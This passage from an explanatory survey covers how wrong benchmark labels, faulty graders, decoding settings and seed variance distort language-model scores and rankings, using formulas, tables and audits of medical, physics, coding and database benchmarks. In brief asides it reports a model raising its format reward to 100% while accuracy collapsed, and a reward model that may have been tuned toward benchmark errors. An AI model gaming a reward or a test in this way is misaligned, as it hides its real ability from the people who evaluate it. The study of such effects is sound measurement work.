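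Ye and colleagues combined the three related tests in a regression and estimated an average gap of 0.93 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.5 points. This interval is also too narrow. It is about as wide as it would be if the 150,048 answers were independent, but they are repeated samples from 3,126 questions, and the two trained models again come from one run each.

Ye and colleagues trained models on two sets of labels but do not report how those models score on the original test labels. If the model trained on new labels also did better there, labeling conventions could not explain its advantage. If it did worse, then each model had at least partly learned the conventions of its training labels, and only the 50 questions that physicians answered could be used to judge which conventions are better. A worse score seems more likely, given how often the old and new labels disagree. In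 that case, a developer who had only the original benchmark would have rejected the model that agrees more often with physicians.

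## How wrong reference answers change benchmark scores and rankings

In the medical audit, four frontier models scored 16 to 23 points lower on the old labels than on the new ones. The size of this gap depends on the share of wrong labels and on how the model answers the mislabelled questions.

### The score as a sum of two parts

Let e be the share of questions whose reference label is wrong. Let a be the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled questions, and m the share of mislabelled questions on which its answer matches the wrong label. If the verifier makes no mistakes of its own, the measured score is

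S = (1 − e) a + e m

A model that is always right has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e, which is 90% when 10% of the labels are wrong. A model can score higher only by giving some of the wrong answers in the key.

True accuracy is the same sum with m replaced by t, the share of mislabelled questions that the model answers correctly. Label errors therefore lower the score by e(t − m). With 10% of the labels wrong, the perfect model loses 10 points. A weak model that answers 30% of the mislabelled questions correctly and matches the wrong label on another 10% loses 2 points. Strong models usually lose the most because they answer more of the mislabelled questions correctly, so the gap between the scores of strong and weak models shrinks.

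For the order of two models to change, they must differ in how they answer the mislabelled questions. In this invented example, 10% of the labels are wrong:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labelled questions | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on mislabelled questions | 90% | 50% |
| Matches with the wrong label | 0% | 50% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 81.5% |
| Measured score | 81% | 81.5% |

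Model A's lead of 8.5 points has become a deficit of half a point. If model B had matched none of the wrong labels, it would have scored 76.5% and stayed behind. In general, B overtakes A when

m_B − m_A > (a_A − a_B) × (1 − e) / e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, model B needs a nine-point lead over model A in agreement with the wrong labels to offset each percentage point by which it trails on the correctly labeled questions. If 30% are wrong, it needs a lead of only 2.3 points. A higher error rate therefore makes it easier for B to overtake A, but B still has to match the wrong labels more often than A does.

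### Corrected answers and dropped questions in physics

Physicists report that frontier models are strong at physics, yet these models have scored low on physics benchmarks. To find out why, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026) tested three models on six benchmarks and had physicists decide whether each apparent error was the fault of the model, the grader or the benchmark.

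The best-known of the six is HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. After the audit, the scores of two models with access to tools rose: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from 47.3% to 78.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 47.0% to 75.7%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools, rose from 41.0% to 64.9%.

The HLE-Physics figures show the effect of dropping questions rather than correcting labels. The reviewers read the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. They attributed 86 failures to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model, then dropped the 86 questions.

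Dropping questions could raise a score on its own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on 202 questions, equivalent to about 95.5 correct answers. If it had earned all of that credit on the 116 questions that remained, its score on them would have been 82.3%. The table applies the same calculation to all six benchmarks. The scores are GPT-5.6-Sol's, in per cent, averaged over four attempts (five for the original CritPt score).

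| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Highest score from dropping alone | Score after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0 | 100 | 92.1 |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5 | 30.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 94.6 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3 | 41.9 | 87.5 |

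On HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, dropping questions could explain the entire rise. The rise can still be legitimate, because a question without a valid answer can't measure a model's ability. But removing questions that a model has failed raises its score whether or not the questions are flawed, so the result depends on the reviewers' judgment. The reviewers were doctoral students who could see the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI. Two of them read 84 of the 98 HLE-Physics questions, and they disagreed on 24. In 13 of those cases, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. Even if all 13 were valid questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got wrong and the reviewers dropped, restoring them would leave its score at about 71%.

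On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, dropping questions explains at most five points of the rise in scores. Most of the rise came from replacing rule-based graders with a language model. In one PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and got no credit, although this equals the label, √6P/18. Across the three benchmarks built from public material (these two and UGPhysics), the reviewers attributed only 4 of 152 failures to the model, 91 to the grader and 57 to the benchmark, so these figures reflect faulty graders more than wrong labels.

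CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, gives the best estimate of how much correction changes scores. Experts reviewed every question, whether or not a model had failed it, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and the grader stayed the same. Scores then rose by 26 points, of which dropping the one question explains at most 1.2. But the repairs often changed the question as well as the label, so the rise reflects both clearer questions and better labels. For example, in a multiple-choice question on a model of magnetism, the experts added missing assumptions and changed the reference answer from two of the options to three.

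The share of flawed questions found in an audit is not the e of the formula, so subtracting it from 100% does not give a strict ceiling. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 61% on this benchmark, but if all 30 faulty questions had had wrong labels, a model that was always right would have scored 40%. A question with a missing assumption may still have a label that a model can reach by guessing what the writer meant.

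The largest rise among the expert-written sets is the hardest to interpret. The official answers to CritPt, a set of research-level problems, are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own. Before anyone repaired a question, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems they reviewed. The outside tester Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on all 70. Even if the model had earned all of its reported credit on those 56 problems, it would have scored 40% on them. The other 42 points must come from differences in reference answers, grading or test conditions, which are hard to separate while the official answers are secret.

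The audit also moved GPT-5.6-Sol from last of the three models to first on PHYBench. However, its new lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.3 points on 87 questions, and the reviewers considered a question for removal only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed it, which favours that model.

### Coding benchmarks near their ceiling

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software-repair tasks with hidden tests. Progress on it had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% of the audited tasks were extremely difficult or impossible to pass because of faults in the tests or the description.

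That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If those 82 are impossible to pass and the other tasks are sound, a model that always writes a correct fix would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. A developer who saw the slowdown could easily have attributed it to the models.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points, more than the total improvement over the previous six months. The tests for one of them require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the software had gained this parameter around a certain version, so its training data evidently included material about the fix.

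OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with human supervision identified 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate team of engineers identified 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, above the 70% ceiling given by 1 − e. Even if that model passed every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests too weak to reject incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated pipeline. These label errors raise scores, and may do so for both strong and careless models.

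### Leaderboards before and after correction

Label errors changed model rankings before the current language models existed. Land and Bikel cite Northcutt and colleagues (2021), who found errors throughout widely used test sets and traced how those errors affected the rankings.

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) examines BIRD, the database benchmark that Zhu and Kang used for their training trial. Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They then ran 16 publicly available agents (programs that use a language model to write database queries) on the original and corrected versions.

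Twelve agents scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. An agent called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader fell to seventh, and some agents moved nine places. The rank correlation between the orders before and after correction was 0.32, where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. The order on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the order on the full development set, so the sample was fairly representative.

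For two questions that ask for a count, the annotators' query counted duplicates because it lacked the keyword DISTINCT. When Jin and Zhu corrected these reference queries, an agent called SFT CodeS-15B lost credit because it had made the same mistake, while another agent, CHESS, gained credit because it had counted properly. With 100 questions, each is worth one point, so these two corrections alone changed the gap between the agents by four points.

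Wrong labels account for only part of the reordering. The researchers also rewrote 19 questions and corrected the background information supplied with 17, so the agents had clearer instructions on the second run. Of the 26 questions on which CHESS went from wrong to right, 12 had a change only in the reference query. The correlation of 0.32 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, because only 16 agents were compared. There is good evidence that the order changed, but the new order of agents with similar scores is not much more trustworthy than the old one.

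Regrading the same responses avoids the problem of changed instructions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) did this in an audit of nine benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case. In one of them, RuleArena Tax, the model calculates how much tax someone owes. On one line of the tax form, the taxpayer must enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative number, but the program that produced the labels omitted this step. In one case, the omission turned a $703 bill into a $387 refund. Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 labels.

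Correcting the reference answers raised the number of accepted answers from 241 to 261 for GPT6 Luna, from 209 to 224 for Haiku 5.5 and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4 31B. The order stayed the same, but Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 cases to 4. Gemma, the weakest model, had lost the most to the wrong labels because it had handled the omitted step correctly in nearly all of the affected cases. How much a model loses depends on its accuracy on the mislabelled questions, which may not match its accuracy on the rest.

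On another of the nine benchmarks, a set of 96 tax questions in LegalBench, the ranking of the three models changed after corrections to the scorer alone, with the labels left as they were. The scorer had deleted decimal points, so it treated $259,487.13 as about 26 million dollars. After Xiao and Cai fixed this and a smaller fault in how it handled zero, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 per model to between 87 and 91, and Luna fell from first to last. Each model answered each question only once, and at most four accepted answers separated the models, so neither ranking is good evidence of which model is better.

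Evaluation settings can matter more than label errors. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark stopped every response at the first line break, which cut off a reasoning model before it gave an answer. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points. When the researchers applied the same settings for prompts, generation and grading wherever the tasks allowed, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

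A limit on a model's score can sometimes be calculated from the data alone, without deciding which labels are wrong. PolicyGuardBench tests whether models can tell if a record of actions violates a policy. Its stricter test set has 11,545 items, including 60 groups in which the inputs are identical but the labels differ. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input must miss at least 61 of these labels, so it cannot score above 99.5%.

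### Finding wrong labels from the pattern of answers

Since strong models lose credit on mislabelled questions, one can look for questions that strong models fail and weaker ones pass. Land and Bikel do this with item response theory, a statistical method from the design of human exams. It describes the probability that a model with ability θ matches a question's label as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−k(θ − b)))

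Here b is the question's difficulty and k is how sharply it separates strong from weak models. A very weak model matches the label with probability c, and an arbitrarily strong one with probability d. For each question, the researchers fit the curve with d fixed at 1 and again with d fixed at 0. When d is 0, the chance of matching the label falls as ability rises, so the label is suspect if that curve fits the answers better.

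The method was applied to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Excluding questions with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspect labels were wrong. The method flagged 874 questions, and 81% of these had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. That 3% amounts to about 550 questions that the method missed, compared with about 700 that it found. The method is a good way to decide which labels to check first, but a benchmark without flagged questions may still contain many errors.

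GPT-5.4, a language model, produced the accuracy figures by weighing the judgments of several strong models. Where strong models make the same error, the method may flag a correct label as wrong, and GPT-5.4 may confirm the mistake. The method also can't detect a wrong label that every model matches, because there is then no pattern to analyse.

A simpler version of the idea worked much less well in cybersecurity. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which most of their ten models disagreed with the label. An automated checker with access to search examined 998 of them, confirmed an error in only 23.8%, and judged 65.4% to be false alarms. This is probably mainly because a majority vote does not give more weight to strong models and ten models are too few to reveal a trend with ability. The 23.8% also covers all the flagged questions the checker examined, not just the most suspect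 ones. Replacing each flagged label with the majority answer would have introduced more errors than it removed.

Land and Bikel found that many of the wrong labels came from mechanical rules, such as marking a response correct because it passed a format check, and that others came from mistakes in an older dataset. These errors follow a pattern, so a model trained on related data can learn to reproduce them.

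Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores highly on a leaderboard for reward models, may have done so. On the preference benchmarks in the audit, it agreed with 78% of the labels that the method had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. On a benchmark with 5% wrong labels, that difference would add two points to its score. Its training data included 40 million pairs of responses from public collections that overlap with the benchmarks' sources. The higher agreement could come from direct exposure to the test questions or from tuning towards these particular benchmarks.

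### When training and test labels share errors

Developers often take their training and test questions from the same source, so the two sets contain the same kinds of mistake. Training on the flawed labels then raises m, the rate at which the model matches wrong labels in the test, and cleaning the training data lowers it. Suppose 20% of the test labels are wrong, and compare two copies of a model:

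| | Trained on flawed labels | Trained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labelled questions | 75% | 80% |
| Accuracy on mislabelled questions | 40% | 80% |
| Matches with the wrong label | 50% | 10% |
| True accuracy | 68% | 80% |
| Measured score | 70% | 66% |

Clean training has made the model 12 points more accurate but lowered its benchmark score by 4 points. This can happen only if the model applies what it learns from a wrong training label to other questions, as with the faulty medical scripts.

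In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) compared cleaned and uncleaned training sets on both cleaned and uncleaned test sets. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of paired chatbot responses, each pair labelled with the response a person preferred. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other and, unlike GRPO, uses no rollouts or verifier. The test score is the share of pairs that the trained model ranks in the same order as the label.

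To find errors, the researchers looked for pairs whose labels conflicted with those of similar pairs and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the most suspicious 5%. It identified 3,873 wrong labels among 160,800 in training and 191 among 8,552 in the test. The researchers then swapped the preferred and rejected responses where that fixed the error and removed most of the other faulty pairs. The results, in per cent, were:

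| Test labels | Original training labels | Repaired training labels | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.45 | 68.96 | 0.51 |
| Errors removed | 69.19 | 69.76 | 0.57 |
| Errors repaired | 69.18 | 69.77 | 0.59 |

As the theory predicts, the gain is smaller on the original test labels than on the repaired ones, but only by 0.08 points, or about six pairs. Chance differences between runs are larger than that. Another run on the repaired training data, with an earlier version of the training software, gained only 0.10 points on the original test labels and 0.30 on the repaired ones.

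The effect is clearer on the 142 test pairs whose labels Song and colleagues reversed. They continued training from a shared checkpoint, using five seeds for each training set. Models trained on repaired labels agreed with the corrected test labels on 71.9% of these pairs, compared with 68.3% for models trained on unrepaired labels, and every model in the first group scored higher than every model in the second. Each pair has only two possible orders, so the same models would score 28.1% and 31.7% with the original test labels. On these pairs, the original benchmark therefore makes the models with repaired training labels look 3.6 points worse. The total score barely changes, because these pairs make up less than 2% of the test.

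The model also did not learn to reproduce the flawed labels it was trained on. It chose the corrected label on more than two thirds of the reversed pairs, presumably because only about 2% of its training labels were wrong and the rest trained it the opposite way. In the medical and database benchmarks, where the share of wrong labels is many times higher, shared errors could hide much more.

The experiment also shares a weakness with the medical one, because the same judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided which labels were wrong in both the training and test data. When the researchers also gave the suspicious test pairs to two other language models, all three models agreed on only 48% of them. Some of the gain on the reversed pairs may therefore reflect Gemini's preferences.

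Correcting the training and test sets independently reduces this problem, but only as far as the test corrections are complete. Arcwise had corrected 161 questions in Zhu and Kang's database test, but Jin and Zhu examined what appears to be the same set and found errors in 263, including those 161. About 100 flawed questions may therefore have remained in the corrected test. If the original training set contained similar mistakes, Zhu and Kang would have underestimated the benefit of training on clean data.

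## How large a difference must be to survive label errors

In the previous section, correcting the labels changed the ranking of the database agents but not that of the three models on the tax benchmark. A reader who has only two published scores cannot regrade the answers, but can still calculate how much wrong labels might have changed the difference between the scores. The difference also varies by chance with the choice of questions, the sampling of answers and, in reinforcement learning, the training run.

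### The largest possible shift

By the score formula in the previous section, a share e of wrong labels changes a model's score by e(m − t), where m and t are the model's rates of matching the wrong label and of answering correctly on the mislabelled questions. For two models A and B, the measured gap therefore differs from the true gap by

shift = e [ (m_A − t_A) − (m_B − t_B) ]

Each difference in round brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the shift lies between −2e and 2e. If the measured gap is larger than 2e, the model with the higher score answered more of these questions correctly. With 5% of the labels wrong, any gap above 10 points is large enough, whatever the models answered.

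The factor of 2 arises because one wrong label can change both models' scores. If A matches the wrong label and B gives the right answer, A is marked correct and B is marked wrong, so A's lead is two questions too large. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, ten such labels can give one of two equally good models a lead of 2 percentage points.

The bound holds without any assumptions about the models, but it soon becomes too wide to be useful as the share of wrong labels grows. If 22% of the labels are wrong, as in the medical benchmark, only a gap of more than 44 points is certain to keep its sign when the labels are corrected.

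### Why the shift is usually much smaller

The worst case requires one model to match every wrong label and the other to answer every mislabelled question correctly. A mislabelled question can shift the gap between their scores only if their answers differ, because identical answers receive the same credit.

On the tax benchmark, 27 of the 300 labels were wrong, so the bound was 18 points. Correcting those labels changed the gaps between the three models by 5 to 10 cases, or 1.7 to 3.3 points. In the medical audit, where the old and new labels disagreed on 286 of 887 questions, the bound was 64 points, but the gap between any two of the four frontier models changed by at most 7 points.

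Larger shifts are plausible when the models have learned from different data. For the reward model that stood out in Land and Bikel's audit, m was 0.78, compared with 0.38 for similar models. If each question offers only two responses, a model that doesn't match the wrong label is right, so m − t is 0.56 for the first model and −0.24 for the others. The shift is therefore 0.8e, or 4 points when 5% of the labels are wrong, which is less than half of the bound.

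*SALUS* (2026), a paper on automated audits of database benchmarks, estimates that about 37% of the labels in BIRD's development set are wrong, or 564 of 1,534. It assumes that correcting each one moves the gap between two systems by two questions, the maximum possible, in a random direction. Most of these movements cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of 2√564 / 1,534, or 3.1 percentage points. For 95% confidence that a lead will survive the corrections, it must be 1.645 times that, or about 5.1 points. The top system on the development leaderboard does not lead any of the next 20 by that much.

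The threshold may be too high, because many corrections would not change the gap. It may also be too low, because corrections may not favor one system or the other at random. If annotators often omit a certain keyword and one system has learned to omit it too, correcting those labels will always count against that system. BIRD's development ranking agrees more closely with its hidden test ranking (a rank correlation of 0.66) than the random model predicts (0.41). Errors common to both sets or an overestimate of the noise could explain this.

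*Whose Gold?* (2026) measured how a leaderboard changes when a different group of annotators supplies the labels. The differences between models' scores shifted with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping ranks. In a leaderboard of 20 evenly spaced models, with 1.1 points between neighbours, at least one model is almost certain to change rank. The 2e bound treats each label as either right or wrong, so it does not cover disagreements between annotators.

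### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a lead may not hold on other questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions and recommends comparing models question by question. The difference between the two scores on a question is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. If the scores differ on a share d of n questions and A leads by g, the standard error of the lead is approximately

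√( (d − g²) / n )

When the lead is small, g² hardly matters, and the 95% margin is about 1.96 √(d/n):

| Questions (n) | Share scored differently (d) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 19.6 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 15.2 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,047 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The 13.5-point gap on the 50 questions that physicians answered in the medical audit would fall within the margin in the second row. But the true margin for that gap is somewhat smaller, because the scores are averaged over many responses.

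Published results seldom include d, but a reader can estimate the margin from the published score and the size of the benchmark. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when two models have similar scores, the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. Two models that score about 80% therefore differ on about 16% of the questions, and with 500 questions the margin is 3.5 points.

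Part of this variation comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Averaging several responses per question reduces that part. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, the smallest difference that a test would detect four times out of five is 13.2 points with one response per question and 7.5 points with ten. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing results question by question and averaging responses can together reduce the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

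The variation that remains after averaging comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions can reduce it. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes about 969 questions, even if the answers contain no randomness. The questions must also be independent. On one reading test, where many questions refer to the same passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gave.

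More questions do nothing about label bias, because a larger benchmark from the same source has the same share of wrong labels. The margin equals a bias of size b when

n = 1.96² d / b²

When d is 0.2, the margin is 5 points at about 307 questions and 1 point at about 7,700. On a 50-question test, chance is therefore usually a bigger problem than label bias. On a 10,000-question test, a 1-point label bias shifts the measured gap by more than the margin. Since the bias does not average out, a cautious reader adds it to the margin instead of treating it as another random error.

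These margins apply to two models chosen in advance. On a large leaderboard, luck has probably helped raise the leader's score, an effect called the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this effect by repeatedly resampling the questions and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, where two of the 173 models shared the lead at 79.2%, the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. The benchmark could not reliably rank the models within a leading group of 13.

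### Seeds and checkpoints

Experiments on label noise compare training methods, so a meaningful difference in scores must also allow for variation between random seeds. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares a new variant of GRPO with the original. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the variant beat the original on AIME 2024 by 1.15 points with one seed and 7.92 with another.

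Changing the random seed can even reverse the sign of a difference. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), another variant's pass@1 on AIME was 1.0 point above GRPO's with the seed used in the paper's main experiment, but 0.1 and 0.5 points below it with two others. The variant led in pass@256 with every seed, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, so that result is more credible.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning with small budgets, gives a formula for the number of seeds that each training method needs:

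seeds ≈ 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

Δ is the true difference between the methods and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With this many runs, an experimenter would detect the difference four times out of five. In Verma's experiments, σ was about 5 points, so detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point difference 44 and a 2-point difference almost 100. Very few experimenters train with that many seeds. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reviewed 42 papers on assigning credit in reinforcement learning and found repeated training runs in one of the 15 papers on reasoning and nine of the other 27.

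But σ is not always that large. In *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on models that operate graphical interfaces, three GRPO runs from the same starting checkpoint differed by at most 0.9 points. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.4 to 0.6 points, with 32 responses per question and scores averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. This averaging probably explains much of why σ is smaller there, since σ also includes the randomness of the evaluation. With a σ of 0.5, four seeds per method would be enough to detect a difference of 1 point.

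An experimenter therefore has to measure σ for each setup, and three seeds give a poor estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for σ from three runs extends from about half the observed value to about six times it. Plesner and colleagues used three to six seeds in their main experiment, and their intervals were several points wide for losses of less than one point.

The winner's curse also applies within a single run when the best checkpoint is chosen by its benchmark score. One of Verma's search agents scored 66.7% on a trivia test of about 36 questions, where a single score has a margin of error of 16 points. The same checkpoint scored 55.6% on 500 questions. *DyJR* (2026) acknowledges that selecting checkpoints on the benchmark can inflate results, though the best checkpoint was always the last in the runs it compares.

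An experimenter can average several late checkpoints as well as fixing the step in advance. Wang compared two software-engineering runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one response per question, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. This is good evidence that the two models differ, but it does not show that another pair of seeds would give the same result.

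### Decoding and answer extraction

The same trained model can also receive very different scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models with 20 seeds each and found that accuracy on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Changing the sampling temperature changed average accuracy by up to 15 points, and running the same evaluation on different computers changed it by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small tests.

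Under standardised conditions, many published gains from reinforcement learning disappeared. The reported gains for the OpenRS family of models were 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. In the new evaluation, one of these models scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it was trained from.

Decoding settings can reverse a comparison. Verma describes a 14-billion-parameter model that seemed, under greedy decoding, to have gained 16.7 points from training. When the model was allowed to write out its reasoning before answering, the gain became a loss of 23.6 points, averaged over four seeds.

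Scores also depend on the program that extracts and compares the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, each written in a different but equivalent form. Berriche and colleagues found a median difference of 1.3 points between extraction methods on the cybersecurity benchmarks, but the largest difference was 79.7 points. The choice of extraction method therefore usually changes a score little, but a reader cannot tell from the score alone when the change is large.

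A small experiment from June 2026 shows how these choices can make one GRPO run look like a success or a failure. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarded responses whose last number was the right answer. Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.5% when sampled responses were scored by that same rule, but fell from 46% to 32% when responses were generated with greedy decoding and judged by a language model. In another run, which rewarded only the required format, the reward rose from 44% to 100% while accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%.

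The second result is too large to be measurement noise. The first is much less certain, because a drop of seven questions out of 50 on the greedy test is within the margin in the table above. The experiment also used a single seed and a very small model, so it shows that measures can give conflicting results, but not how often they do.

### Auditing a gap

Someone with access to the questions and responses can measure the effect of label errors instead of assuming the worst case. Suppose, with invented counts, model A leads model B on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and their scores differ on 200 of them. Both models ran with the same prompts, decoding settings and extraction program. The example applies the same audit to a lead of 2 points and a lead of 10.

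The first step is to estimate e from a random sample of labels. If experts check 200 randomly chosen labels and find 10 wrong, the estimate of e is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 9%. Sampling only the questions that models fail would give too high an estimate, because wrong labels are more common among them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found many wrong labels in image benchmarks built from earlier models' failures. On one of these benchmarks, accepting corrected labels as well as the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%.

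An automated checker can examine the whole benchmark, but its own errors need correcting. *SALUS* does this with a sample of 200 labels that people have checked:

e = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

On the November 2025 version of BIRD, the checker flagged 37.2% of the labels. In the sample, it had flagged 86% of the wrong labels and 9% of the correct ones. The formula gives an error rate of about 37%, with an interval from 30% to 43%. This is close to the flagged share only because the missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out.

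The next step is to regrade every question on which the two models gave different answers. This includes questions on which neither answer matched the label, since one may still be correct. Suppose there are 50 such questions, in addition to the 200 on which the scores differ. The models gave the same answer on the other 750, so those can't affect the gap, and reviewing a quarter of the benchmark is enough.

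The reviewers should not know which model gave which answer. A language model used as a reviewer should judge each case several times, because *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that single verdicts changed on repetition in 13.6% of cases on average. Questions with no valid answer should be removed for both models and counted separately.

Suppose the reviewers find 38 wrong labels among the 250 questions:

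| Answers to the mislabelled question | Questions | Change in A's lead (questions) |
|---|---|---|
| A matched the wrong label, B was right | 12 | −24 |
| B matched the wrong label, A was right | 5 | +10 |
| A matched the wrong label, B gave another wrong answer | 6 | −6 |
| B matched the wrong label, A gave another wrong answer | 3 | +3 |
| A was right, B gave another wrong answer | 8 | +8 |
| B was right, A gave another wrong answer | 4 | −4 |
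| Total | 38 | −13 |

The correction takes 1.3 points from A's lead. The report of the comparison should then give the gap before and after, each with its margin:

| | Before regrading | After regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Small lead | 2.0 ± 2.8 | 0.7 ± 2.8 |
| Large lead | 10.0 ± 2.7 | 8.7 ± 2.7 |

The 2-point lead was already smaller than its margin of error before the audit, so the audit was hardly worth doing. Detecting a true difference of that size 80% of the time would take about 3,900 questions with one response each. The labels on a benchmark that large would still need checking, because wrong labels on 1% of the questions could produce the whole lead.

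The 10-point lead is well outside its margin, but the 2e bound alone could not confirm it. At the estimated error rate of 5%, the bound is exactly 10 points, and at the upper end of the interval it is 18. Regrading does confirm the lead, provided the reviewers are mostly right, because it measures how the two models answered the mislabelled questions.

A is therefore the better model on questions of this kind, but this does not yet show that its training method is better. If each lead is an average over three seeds per method and the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, the margin for training alone is about 4.5 points. Including the sampling error raises the margin to a little over 5 points, which the corrected lead of 8.7 points still exceeds. With a standard deviation of 5 points, as in Verma's experiments, the margin for training alone exceeds 11 points, so a lead of 8.7 points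 could still be due to the seeds.
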